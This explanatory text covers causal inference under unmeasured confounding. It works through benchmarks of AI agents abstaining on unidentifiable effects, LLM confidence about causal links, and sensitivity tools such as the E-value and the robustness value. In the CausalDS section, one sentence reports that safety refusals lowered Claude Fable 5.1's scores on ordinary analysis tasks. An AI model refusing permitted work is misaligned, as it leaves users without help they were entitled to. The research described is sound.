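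Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink's effect on health and changed only the brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called HealthPlus and harmful when it was called UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial every time. Each model was therefore right in two of the four combinations of name and data, and researchers could tell only from the simulation that none of them had followed the data.

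Simulated worlds are limited because they contain only the causes their designers thought of. A sleep coach could be perfectly calibrated on simulated nights with coffee, stress and alarms, but still confidently name the wrong cause when a user's new medication keeps them awake.

Injecting faults makes the test more realistic because the software actually fails. Pham and colleagues caused six kinds of fault, such as memory leaks and lost network packets, in five services of each test system and repeated each combination three times. Because they caused the faults themselves, they knew the cause of all 90 failures in each system. But in the largest system they put faults in only five of 64 services, and the six kinds of fault did not include misunderstandings between teams or outages at other companies. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), which uses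 a similar set of faults, acknowledges that other software and faults could behave differently.

Knowing the true fault also isn't enough to tell whether the reasoning behind a diagnosis was sound. The main benchmark that Lu and colleagues used lists the faulty service for each failure but not how the fault spread. They had to add and hand-check the route for each failure before they could tell a well-reasoned diagnosis from a lucky guess.

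Of these sources, only experiments can use the user's own nights. Tossing a coin each day to decide whether the user drinks coffee would show coffee's average effect and, if coffee never improves a night, the share of bad nights it caused. This could reveal that a coach's usual 80 percent confidence is far too high, but not which nights the coach got right. Researchers also can't randomly assign some causes, such as a family quarrel or a week of flu.

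### What a confidence interval leaves out

Many systems report a confidence interval instead of a probability. A procedure for 95 percent intervals should produce an interval that includes the true value in 95 percent of samples. Researchers can test the procedure by measuring its coverage, which is how often its intervals include the true value.

The usual formula for a 95 percent interval assumes that estimates centre on the true value and differ from it only because the sample is limited. Because the log leaves out stress, the coach's estimates centre on 15 minutes of lost sleep per cup instead of the true 5. Its interval would include the true value about one time in eight after 30 nights, and less than one time in a thousand after 100 nights.

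*Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* tested how often 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect in simulated medical studies. With an unmeasured confounder, they did so only 31 percent of the time. The paper then corrected the intervals using negative controls, which are outcomes the treatment can't affect, so any apparent effect on them must be an error. The corrected intervals contained the true effect between 79 and 91 percent of the time when the negative controls had the same bias as the outcome of interest, but only 36 percent of the time when they did not.

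Negative controls, which are outcomes that neither treatment is thought to affect, also provide some known answers in real data. *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis* compared two drugs and found that 91 to 96 percent of the confidence intervals for these outcomes included "no effect", about as many as expected without bias. This is reassuring about the data sources, but the check would have missed a confounder that affects only the outcome of interest.

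### Agents that should decline to answer

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests whether AI agents recognize when the data cannot answer a causal question. For each test case, a program generates a causal graph, equations for it and a table of data. Language models then give the variables realistic names and write a story that describes the graph, and automatic checks compare the story with the graph. The agent receives the story, a question and usually the data, and can write and run code. For some questions the effect is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it, and the only correct response is to abstain.

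In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and the soil's unmeasured permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. The causal structure is the same as when free office coffee leads people to drink more cups, the coffee worsens their sleep, and unrecorded stress affects both. The agent has to say which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion, or say that the effect is not identifiable.

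Statisticians call the subsidy an instrument because it changes irrigation and affects erosion only through irrigation. Under a further assumption, we can use it to estimate the effect of irrigation on farms where the subsidy changes the farmer's decision, but not the average effect over all farms. The question was about that average, so the correct answer is "not identifiable". At least seven of the twelve agents got this wrong in all three attempts.

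The agents' most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it was not, and their written reasoning shows that they made this error in different ways. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy might not give the average effect, then guessed that the question came from a course where the other answer was expected. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed a linear relationship that was not in the story. Neither had misread the graph, and every agent reconstructed the graphs almost perfectly.

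The researchers gave every agent two exams, three times each. The realistic exam has 100 tasks in proportions drawn from real datasets, and the hard exam has 200, most of them with noisy measurements. On the yes-or-no, other fixed-answer and abstention tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1 percent in the realistic exam and 90.4 percent in the hard one. The next best agent passed 81.4 percent in the realistic exam and 85.4 percent in the hard one.

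The table scores answering and abstaining separately. "Answers" is the share of correct responses to fixed-answer questions that the agent was right to attempt. "Abstention" is the share of correct decisions among questions where the agent should have abstained or did abstain.

| Agent | Answers, realistic | Abstention, realistic | Answers, hard | Abstention, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.8% | 77.9% | 99.4% |
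| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0% | 48.0% | 85.1% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.0% | 54.6% | 85.0% | 74.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.5% | 52.1% | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60.4% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96.4% | 45.8% | 81.8% | 67.2% |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 98.0% | 47.9% | 85.7% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 59.2% | 87.7% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 34.4% | 86.1% | 48.6% |
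| Qwen 3.6 35B | 89.8% | 41.2% | 76.6% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.5% | 29.1% | 69.5% | 35.2% |

On the realistic exam, several agents correctly answered nearly every identifiable question but abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. Abstaining is correct on just 16 of that exam's questions, so each one is worth about six percentage points and small differences between agents mean little. The hard exam has 56 such questions. Safety refusals also lowered Claude Fable 5.1's results on the realistic exam.

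Abstaining more often does not by itself solve the problem. On the hard exam, GPT-5.5 refused to answer a question that had an answer in 16.8 percent of its abstention decisions. Its rate of missed abstentions was lower, at 10.5 percent. Many of the mistaken refusals came from graphs where the frontdoor criterion applies. The agent identified an unmeasured common cause and abstained, although a measured variable carried the whole effect.

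Some agents also abstained from an unanswerable question on one attempt and answered it on another. The realistic exam includes five identification questions where abstaining is correct. Qwen 3.6 35B abstained at least once on each of the five, but it abstained on all three attempts for only one. A user who asked only once could not detect this inconsistency.

This test is easier than a sleep coach's task in one important way: the stories mention the unmeasured cause, so the agent only has to work out what follows from it. A sleep log doesn't mention that stress exists and wasn't measured. GPT-6 Astra's results show that an agent can reliably abstain once it has been told about an unmeasured cause, but they don't show whether it would suspect one that nobody mentioned.

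### Intervals that were too narrow

Leban and colleagues also asked the agents for 95 percent intervals around identifiable effects. Across both exams and all agents, the intervals included the true value only 39 percent of the time. This rate was 79 percent when the data directly recorded every variable in the graph that wasn't meant to stay hidden, and 29 percent with the noisiest measurements. GPT-6 Astra led the realistic exam but came fourth overall on the hard one, mainly because its intervals were weak.

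Of the intervals that missed the true effect, 72.5 percent were centred on an estimate within 25 percent of it but were too narrow. The typical one would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true effect. Most of the rest were centred on a poor estimate.

A developer can't correct for a missing cause by widening every interval by the same factor, because more data narrows the interval without reducing the error. The sleep coach's interval would have to be about 3 times as wide to reach the true effect of coffee after 100 nights, and about 30 times as wide after 10,000.

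### Models' confidence about direct causes

A coach built on a language model may rely on the model's prior assumptions about causes rather than on estimates from data. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, tested such assumptions in twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. They took six published causal graphs from fields such as medicine and ecology and asked, for every ordered pair of variables, whether the first directly causes the second. The prompts gave the variables' names and sometimes descriptions, but no data. The models answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. With five styles of prompt, this came to about 2.5 million questions.

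The models answered "yes" far too often. The table covers pairs with no direct arrow from A to B, where the right answer was "no".

| What the published graph shows | Models said yes | Share of those errors with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A affects B only through other variables | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| B directly causes A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Neither | 28.2% | 78.4% |

The models were somewhat better at identifying that two things are related than how they are related. In the sleep example, such an error would be treating free coffee as a direct cause of bad sleep, when it acts only through the number of cups. Some of the errors may be defensible, since each graph reflects one group of experts' choices about which intermediate steps to include, but this defense is weaker when a model reverses cause and effect.

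The models' stated confidence was worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its average AUC was 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones, so wrong answers tended to come with more confidence than right ones. Some models may have used the scale to rate how likely the causal link was, which would give a correct "no" a low number, but the study did not test this.

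Agreement between answers worked better than stated confidence, though with only six graphs the advantage was not statistically significant. Kumar and colleagues took the majority answer across the five prompts, or across several models, and used the size of the majority as the confidence. For the larger models, agreement across prompts worked best, with an AUC of 0.77 and a calibration error of 0.016, against 0.205 for stated confidence. These errors are not comparable with the ECE of 0.20 above because the researchers squared the gaps before averaging. They correspond to typical gaps of about 13 and 45 percentage points.

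Even then, keeping only the arrows that at least four of the five prompts supported raised the share that were correct only from 25 to 33 percent for the larger models. Agreement also can't reveal a cause that every prompt leaves out. If a developer put the tired user's log into five differently worded prompts, all five answers might well name coffee as the cause, and the coach would report complete agreement.

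### Longer explanations and users' trust

Users seldom see a model's confidence as a number, so they judge it from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 people could do this. Participants read a model's answers to quiz questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

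The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, and this measure separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations did not convey most of the information about likely errors that the probabilities contained.

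In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants trusted the same answer more when its explanation was longer, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

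Participants also gave lower estimates when the text said "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when such phrases matched the model's internal confidence. They showed this by selecting the ratings where the phrase and confidence happened to match, not by running a new trial with a system that chose its own wording.

This remedy works only if the model's internal confidence is deserved. That confidence was a reasonable guide for quiz questions, but the tired user's log makes coffee look like an excellent answer, so a model could have high internal confidence in it. If the model matched its wording to that confidence, it would state the same mistake more emphatically.

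The experiment did not include causal explanations, where a reader has even less to check against than in a quiz. If length has the same effect on them, a coach could gain trust in its claim that coffee was the cause by citing the user's bedtime, step count and heart rate, even if all three would have looked the same after a stressful day without coffee.

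## Sensitivity analysis: how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be

Analysts can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to change their conclusion. The first famous one concerned smoking. By the late 1950s, studies had found that smokers died of lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might both lead people to smoke and give them cancer, in which case smoking could be harmless. No experiment could settle the matter, because nobody could ethically assign people to smoke. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues calculated how common such a hidden factor would have to be among smokers to explain this difference.

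### Cornfield's inequality

Suppose that smoking is harmless and a hidden factor accounts for the whole difference. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the factor and p₀ the share of non-smokers. If only people with the factor ever got lung cancer, smokers would get it p₁/p₀ times as often as non-smokers. If some people without the factor get it too, the two groups are more alike and the ratio is smaller. So the hidden factor can explain the association only if

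p₁/p₀ ≥ RR

where RR is the risk ratio, the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers. With a risk ratio of 9, the factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers, which means that at most 11 percent of non-smokers can have it. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, notes that the ratio for heavy smokers was about 60. For them, the factor would have to be 60 times as common as among non-smokers, of whom fewer than 2 percent could have it. Cornfield and his colleagues argued that nobody could suggest a plausible candidate.

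Fisher was partly right. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, report that geneticists later found variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer. But among people who smoked the same amount, the odds of lung cancer were only about 1.7 times as high for those with two copies as for those with none. That effect is much too weak to explain a ninefold difference, or even the fivefold difference at the lower end of the confidence interval in a large study from 1964.

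### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, combine the strengths of a hidden cause's links to the exposure and to the outcome in one formula. Suppose the hidden cause is at most g times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people, and makes the outcome at most h times as likely. Then it can inflate the risk ratio by a factor of no more than

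B = gh/(g + h − 1)

The E-value is the strength at which a hidden cause with two equally strong links could produce the whole association. Setting g and h equal to E, and B equal to the observed risk ratio, gives

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

A risk ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 3.41. This means that an unmeasured confounder could explain away a doubled risk if it were 3.41 times as common among the exposed and made the outcome 3.41 times as likely, over and above the measured variables. A confounder with two weaker links could not. If one link is weaker, the other has to be stronger, so ratios of 2.5 and 6 would also be enough. (For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst inverts it first.)

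The user with deadlines has bad nights after 54 percent of heavy-coffee days and 26 percent of other days, which gives a risk ratio of 2.08 and an E-value of 3.6. If the calendar is missing, deadlines become an unmeasured confounder. They are four times as common on heavy-coffee days and make a bad night at most 2.5 times as likely, so the bounding factor B is 1.8 and the true risk ratio must be at least 1.14. The true ratio is 1.29. Deadlines can't explain all of the association, but they account for 18 of the 28 percentage points by which bad nights are more common after heavy-coffee days.

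*Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (2014) covers differences in risk as well as ratios. Under its conditions, a yes-or-no confounder can explain away a risk difference only if both of its links, also measured as differences, are larger than that difference. Deadlines meet this condition, because their links are 60 and 30 points and the difference is 28, but they still leave 10 of the 28 points to coffee. A confounder can therefore meet the condition without explaining the whole difference.

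These methods usually assume the worst about the hidden cause. In the 1964 smoking study, exactly one man died of lung cancer in each of 122 matched pairs, and in 110 of them it was the smoker. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) points out that if the hidden cause were a gene, a conventional analysis would assume that every man who died carried it and that none of their partners did. Real genes only change the odds, so a conclusion that survives this test is stronger than the test suggests.

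An imprecise estimate can also be weak evidence despite a large E-value. Zhang and Small discuss a study in which pregnant women who consumed moderate amounts of caffeine were 2.3 times as likely to have a baby of low birth weight, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.2. The E-value is 4.0 for the estimate but only 1.4 for the lower limit. Zhang and Small suggest cocaine use as a possible unmeasured confounder. A later trial randomly assigned pregnant coffee drinkers to switch to decaffeinated coffee or carry on as before, and found no effect on low birth weight.

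### The robustness value

The E-value is designed for risk ratios, whereas the sleep coach estimates minutes of lost sleep per cup. For estimates of that kind, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrite the formula for omitted-variable bias using partial R², the share of the variation left over by the other variables that one more variable explains:

|bias| = √[R²_Y × R²_X/(1 − R²_X)] × s_Y/s_X

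Here R²_X is the share of the variation in the measured factor that the unmeasured cause explains. The measured factor leaves some of the variation in the outcome unexplained, and R²_Y is the share of this that the unmeasured cause explains. The standard deviation of the measured factor is s_X, and the standard deviation of the unexplained variation in the outcome is s_Y. If the analysis adjusts for other variables, all four quantities describe what remains after the adjustment.

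Stress explains 50 percent of the variation in the user's coffee and 33 percent of the variation in their sleep that remains after accounting for coffee. The standard deviation of that remaining variation is 24.5 minutes, and the standard deviation of coffee is 1.41 cups, which gives a ratio of 17.3. The bias is therefore √(0.33 × 0.5/0.5) × 17.3, or 10 minutes a cup, which is the difference between the coach's estimate of 15 minutes a cup and the true effect of 5.

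Nobody can do this calculation without knowing about stress. Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value needs only the log. It is the share of both kinds of variation that an unmeasured cause would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

where f² is the variation in the outcome that the measured factor explains, divided by the variation it leaves unexplained. For the coach, f² is 450/600 = 0.75, so the robustness value is 57 percent. Stress falls short of that on both counts, and so it can't explain away the whole estimate. It still accounts for 10 of the 15 minutes.

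The log can't even show that stress falls short. In this table, each row is one of the three possible truths that fit the same log when stress is normally distributed:

| True minutes lost per cup | Variation in coffee explained by stress | Remaining variation in sleep explained by stress | Coach's estimate | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 15 | 57% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% | 15 | 57% |
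| 15 | 50% | 0% | 15 | 57% |

A robustness value measures how strong a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether a confounder that strong exists, so a high value does not show that the estimate is right.

An analyst can also test for a reduction smaller than a fall to zero, by multiplying f by the fraction of the estimate that the confounder would remove. A confounder that explained 43 percent of both kinds of variation would be enough to cut the coach's estimate from 15 minutes to 5. For a user deciding whether to give up coffee, this figure is probably more useful than the one for a fall to zero.

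Unlike statistical significance, the robustness value doesn't grow with the length of the log. The t-value, which measures how clearly an estimate differs from zero, would be about 9 after 100 nights and 87 after 10,000. The robustness value would be about 57 percent in both cases.

### Benchmarking against measured variables

Few people have an intuition about whether an unmeasured cause could explain 57 percent of the variation in anything. Benchmarking replaces that question with a comparison, such as whether the unmeasured cause could be as strong as a particular measured one.

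Cinelli and Hazlett's main example is a survey of civilians in Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages were more in favour of peace. The robustness value for this estimate is 13.9 percent. Attackers targeted women for sexual violence but otherwise knew little about whom they would hurt, so Cinelli and Hazlett argue that within a village no unmeasured trait is likely to have predicted injury better than gender. A confounder as strong as gender would leave 77 percent of the estimated effect, and one three times as strong would leave 32 percent. This argument is persuasive to the extent that the account of the attacks is correct.

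This comparison can mislead when the measured variable is weak. Suppose the sleep log includes bedtime, which hardly varies and explains 2 percent of the variation in coffee and 3 percent of the remaining variation in sleep. By Cinelli and Hazlett's method, a confounder three times as strong as bedtime would change the coach's estimate by less than 1.5 minutes a cup. But stress is far more than three times as strong as bedtime, so this limit does not apply to it. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that weak variables make results look better, and *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that bias from measured variables need not indicate anything about bias from unmeasured ones.

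A missing cause can also distort the benchmark. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment and an outcome with two unrelated common causes of equal strength, then left one of the causes out. The estimated effect was 0.5, although the treatment had no effect. An analyst who read the measured cause's strength directly from this analysis, and correctly assumed that the hidden cause was equally strong, would still have estimated the true effect at 0.31.

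Among cases with the same treatment, those with more of the measured cause tended to have less of the hidden one, which made the measured cause look too weak. Cinelli and Hazlett's method corrects for this and allows for a true effect of zero. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can also mislead when the measured variables are correlated with the missing one, as a record of deadlines would be with stress.

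### Machine-learning estimators

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, in *Long Story Short* (2021), extend this approach to estimates that use flexible machine-learning models instead of a straight line. Such an estimate can combine a model that predicts the outcome with weights that make exposed and unexposed cases comparable. Leaving out a confounder causes errors in both. The central result, as summarized in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026), is that the bias is the average product of the two errors.

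In the deadline example, leaving out the calendar makes the predicted chance of a bad night wrong by 6 percentage points on 80 percent of days and by 24 points on the rest, a root-mean-square error of 12 points. As in the store's headphones example, every day gets a weight of 2 when the correct weights are 1.25 and 5, a root-mean-square error of 1.5. Multiplying 12 by 1.5 gives 18 points, which is the gap between the raw difference of 28 and the true effect of 10. In general, the product is the largest the bias could be, and the actual bias is smaller if the two errors don't rise and fall together.

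An analyst judges how much more of the variation in the outcome and in the weights an unmeasured cause could explain, and the method turns those judgements into a range for the effect. The bound on exposure odds in recommender systems requires the same kind of judgement.

### When the number serves as reassurance

The main criticism of the E-value is that researchers can report it to reassure readers without asking which hidden causes are plausible. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* argues that the E-value adds no information because it rises almost in proportion to the effect estimate, and that there can be no general rule for when it is too small.

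*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that reported E-values. Only 14 of them concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions. Confidence may have been justified in some of the other 73. But *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index*, a study of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, calls its result "moderately robust" on the basis of an E-value of 1.73, with 1.46 for the confidence limit. An E-value of 1.73 corresponds to a risk ratio of only 1.22. VanderWeele and Ding calculated an E-value of 1.4 for the confidence limit in a study of breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, and thought a confounder of that strength was not implausible.

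Large E-values can mislead too. Zhang and Small describe how the chemist Linus Pauling and a colleague compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. Those who took it survived for about 210 days on average, and the others for about 50. The ratio of those averages gives an E-value of about 8, higher than the 7.2 that VanderWeele and Ding calculated for breastfeeding and infant deaths from respiratory infection. But the comparison did not account for how advanced the cancers were, and a critic found evidence that doctors had judged the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier in their disease. Randomized trials later found that vitamin C had no effect on survival.

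Peng Ding, who developed the E-value with VanderWeele, concedes in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) that it is calculated entirely from the risk ratio or its confidence limits. He argues that it still has a useful meaning of its own, because at least one of the confounder's links must be that strong. He and VanderWeele never proposed a cut-off, and they wrote that the same E-value is better evidence in a study that has measured more of the likely confounders.

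VanderWeele and Mathur go further in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, asking researchers to report the E-value for the confidence interval, name specific unmeasured confounders, and compare the E-value with the known strength of those or similar variables. This is a good answer to the criticism that E-values offer empty reassurance, because it helps readers judge whether a strong enough confounder is plausible. A researcher who followed this advice in the vitamin C study would have had to consider the stage of the disease.

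Naming confounders one at a time can still understate the problem. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) points out that an E-value of 5 may seem too high for one hidden cause to reach, but not for several acting together. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes replacing the threshold with the probability that confounding exceeds it. That probability is closer to what a user wants to know, but calculating it requires a prior for the strength of the confounding, which is as hard to justify as the sleep coach's prior for unrecorded causes.

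### Language models as analysts

In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) tested four language models on four published health studies. They gave each model the studies' exposures, outcomes, measured confounders and effect estimates, and asked it to calculate the E-value, judge whether unmeasured confounding could explain the association, and propose three unmeasured confounders.

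ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated all 11 E-values correctly, although the prompts didn't include the formula. DeepSeek V3 was wrong by up to 0.23. The first three models were more accurate than the paper's own formula, which doesn't invert risk ratios below 1. For a ratio of 0.94, the formula would give 1.18 instead of the correct 1.32.

The models' judgements of whether unmeasured confounding could explain the association were as follows:

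| E-values | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.69 and 4.25 | Both "unlikely" | Both "unlikely" | One "possibly", one "unlikely" | Both "possibly" |
| Five from 1.74 to 2.02 | All "possibly" | All "possibly" | All "possibly" | All "possibly" |
| Four from 1.32 to 1.39 | Two "possibly", two "highly likely" | All "highly likely" | One "possibly", three "highly likely" | All "possibly" |

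Xiang and colleagues consider the first three models' judgements appropriate because they largely follow the size of the E-value, but critics of the E-value object to judging by its size. Cut-offs at 1.5 and 3 would reproduce all of Claude's answers without any knowledge of smoking, back pain or Alzheimer's disease. Nobody knows how much confounding the four studies contained, so the test can't show whether any of the judgements were right.

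The proposed confounders are more promising. For a study of smoking and lung scarring, all four models suggested workplace exposures and genetic susceptibility, neither of which the study had measured. For a study of Alzheimer's drugs and survival, three suggested the severity of the disease, the kind of factor missing from the vitamin C study. ChatGPT suggested diet, sleep quality and stress instead. Gemini also suggested how well patients kept to their treatment, but that comes after the choice of drug, so it can't be a common cause of that choice and survival.

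Newer models have replaced these four, and a sleep coach built on a newer one could ask it the same question about coffee and bad nights. The model would very probably suggest stress. But a model told to name three confounders will name three whether or not any of them had an effect, and the four models weren't asked how strong their confounders were. Without an estimate of strength, a user couldn't tell whether stress accounted for 10 of the coach's 15 minutes, all of them or none.

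## Tests and experiments that reveal an unmeasured cause

An E-value or a robustness value measures how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain away a result, but not whether such a cause exists. To find out, an analyst needs evidence that the original comparison lacks, such as an outcome that the supposed cause can't affect, data from other places or periods, or an experiment.

### Negative controls

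Tonight's coffee can't affect last night's sleep. If the coach finds that heavy-coffee days tend to follow bad nights, something other than an effect of coffee on sleep must link the two. Last night's sleep is a negative control, an outcome on which the true effect must be zero.

Suppose the user's stressful days come in runs, so that four days in five are like the day before. Under the earlier rule for this user's coffee and sleep, each cup would then appear to shorten sleep by 7.5 minutes on the night before the user drank it. A log of 100 nights would probably be enough to detect this.

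The test works only if last night's sleep doesn't affect how much coffee the user drinks today, which is doubtful because people drink coffee when they are tired. A user who is never stressed but has an extra cup after a short night would fail the test, even if the coach had estimated the effect of coffee correctly. The coach could instead use a different control, such as herbal tea. If the user drinks more herbal tea on stressful days and sleeps worse after drinking it, stress is a more likely explanation than the tea.

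The test can also miss a confounder. If stress on one day were unrelated to stress on the next, today's coffee would be unrelated to last night's sleep, and the coach would still overstate the effect of coffee threefold.

In the best-known example, Jackson and colleagues (2006) found in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* that vaccinated people aged 65 and over were 44 percent less likely to die during the influenza season than unvaccinated people. But they were 61 percent less likely to die before the season began, when the vaccine could have prevented hardly any deaths. The likely reason is that people who were already very frail tended not to get vaccinated. The comparison therefore greatly overstated the vaccine's benefit, though this doesn't show that the vaccine was useless.

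A negative control can also show how well an adjustment works. *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) describes the Coronary Drug Project, a heart-disease trial. Among men who received a placebo, the death rate was 13.1 percentage points lower for those who took their pills as instructed than for those who didn't. A placebo can't plausibly have that large an effect on mortality. In 1980, adjusting for the recorded differences between the men reduced the gap only to 9.4 points. Later analyses, with better methods and a better choice of variables, reduced it to 2.5 points.

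### Using two proxies to correct the estimate

Proximal causal inference uses two proxies for an unmeasured cause to remove the bias as well as detect it. Suppose the log records how many meetings the user had and how many work messages arrived in the evening. On stressful days, there are on average two more meetings and four more messages. If stress is the only thing that links these counts to each other and to coffee and sleep, then

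Cov(lost sleep, cups) = b·Var(cups) + k·Cov(messages, cups)

Cov(lost sleep, meetings) = b·Cov(cups, meetings) + k·Cov(messages, meetings)

Here b is the effect of a cup, and k converts messages into the sleep loss caused by the stress they indicate. The log contains every quantity except b and k. With this user's numbers, the equations are 30 = 2b + 2k and 25 = b + 2k, so b is 5 minutes. This is the true effect, and calculating it doesn't require measuring stress.

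Adjusting only for the number of messages would not be enough. If that number also varies for reasons unrelated to stress, with a variance of 4, the adjustment would lower the coach's estimate only from 15 minutes a cup to 11.7. The second proxy makes it possible to correct for how imprecisely the first one tracks stress.

The method requires that coffee doesn't affect the messages, that meetings affect sleep only through stress or coffee, and that meetings and messages are related only through stress. A manager who calls many meetings and also sends many messages would violate the last condition. The proxies also have to track stress fairly closely. If the number of meetings had little to do with stress, every term in the second equation would be near zero, and chance variation would largely determine the answer.

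*Regression-Based Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Effect Modifiers* (2026) addresses trials with conflicting results, perhaps because their participants differed in some unmeasured way that changed how well the treatment worked. Its method uses two proxies to adjust for that difference. If the results still conflict after the adjustment, and the method's other assumptions hold, the trials must also differ in something the proxies don't capture.

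### Estimates that change between places or periods

Suppose the user has had three jobs, and the coach analyses each period separately. Each cup costs 5 minutes of sleep throughout, but the jobs differ in how often they are stressful:

| Stressful days | Average cups a day | Estimated minutes lost per cup |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 14.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 15.0 |

If the coach could assume that coffee always has the same effect on this user, the changing estimates would reveal an unmeasured cause. But the effect itself might have changed, for example because one office had stronger coffee or the user drank it later in the day. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022) point out in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* that this comparison works only if the true effect is fixed, which excludes many real situations.

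Their own approach allows the effect to vary. In each environment (a site, period or group), it examines how people come to receive the treatment and how the outcome depends on it. It assumes these two mechanisms vary independently across environments. In the table, average coffee intake and its estimated effect rise together because both depend on how common stress is. A pattern like this across many environments would suggest a hidden confounder.

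Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) turn this into a more powerful test in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*. They fit one model for the treatment and one for the outcome in each environment, measure how much the two sets of coefficients vary together across environments, and compare that with the result after shuffling the environments. In their simulations, adding environments improved the test more than adding observations to each environment.

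Another test of the method used records of twin births, with US states as the environments and a simulated treatment and outcome. The method detected missing confounders more often than two alternatives did. When all five confounders were in the data, it raised a false alarm less than 5 percent of the time. In other simulations, a simpler test for differences between environments often raised false alarms when nothing was confounded.

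Karlsson and Krijthe say their test can also reject when the mechanisms are not independent or the models have the wrong form. A coach that treated each user as an environment could easily run into the first problem. People whose sleep suffers most from coffee may drink less of it, so the amount they drink and its true effect would be related even without a confounder.

These methods also need environments that differ, so *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) proposes a test for data from a single environment. Such a test must rely on some other feature of the data, because a log of only coffee and sleep can look exactly the same with and without a confounder, as it did when stress was normally distributed.

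### Comparing everyday data with a trial

A randomized trial removes confounding, so a gap between its result and an estimate from observational data can reveal how much confounding those data contain. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) uses this gap to calculate a lower bound on the confounding. It measures confounding by Γ, the largest factor by which an unmeasured cause can multiply or divide the odds of treatment. For each value of Γ, the observational data are compatible with a range of effects. The lower bound is the smallest Γ whose range includes the trial's result, after allowing for chance.

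For the user who drinks a lot of coffee on deadline days and whose log has no calendar, bad nights are 28 percentage points more common after heavy coffee. Suppose a very large trial under the same conditions finds an effect of 10 points. If there is no hidden confounding (Γ = 1), only an effect of 28 points is consistent with the log. The range of consistent effects doesn't include 10 points until Γ is about 1.6, so the hidden confounding must be at least that strong.

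The true Γ is 4, because a deadline raises the odds of heavy coffee from 1 to 4. The bound is much lower because the calculation allows for a hidden cause that perfectly predicts bad nights, which could produce the gap with a smaller Γ, whereas deadlines only make bad nights more likely. In experiments by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, the bound was likewise closer to the truth when the hidden confounder was more strongly correlated with the outcome.

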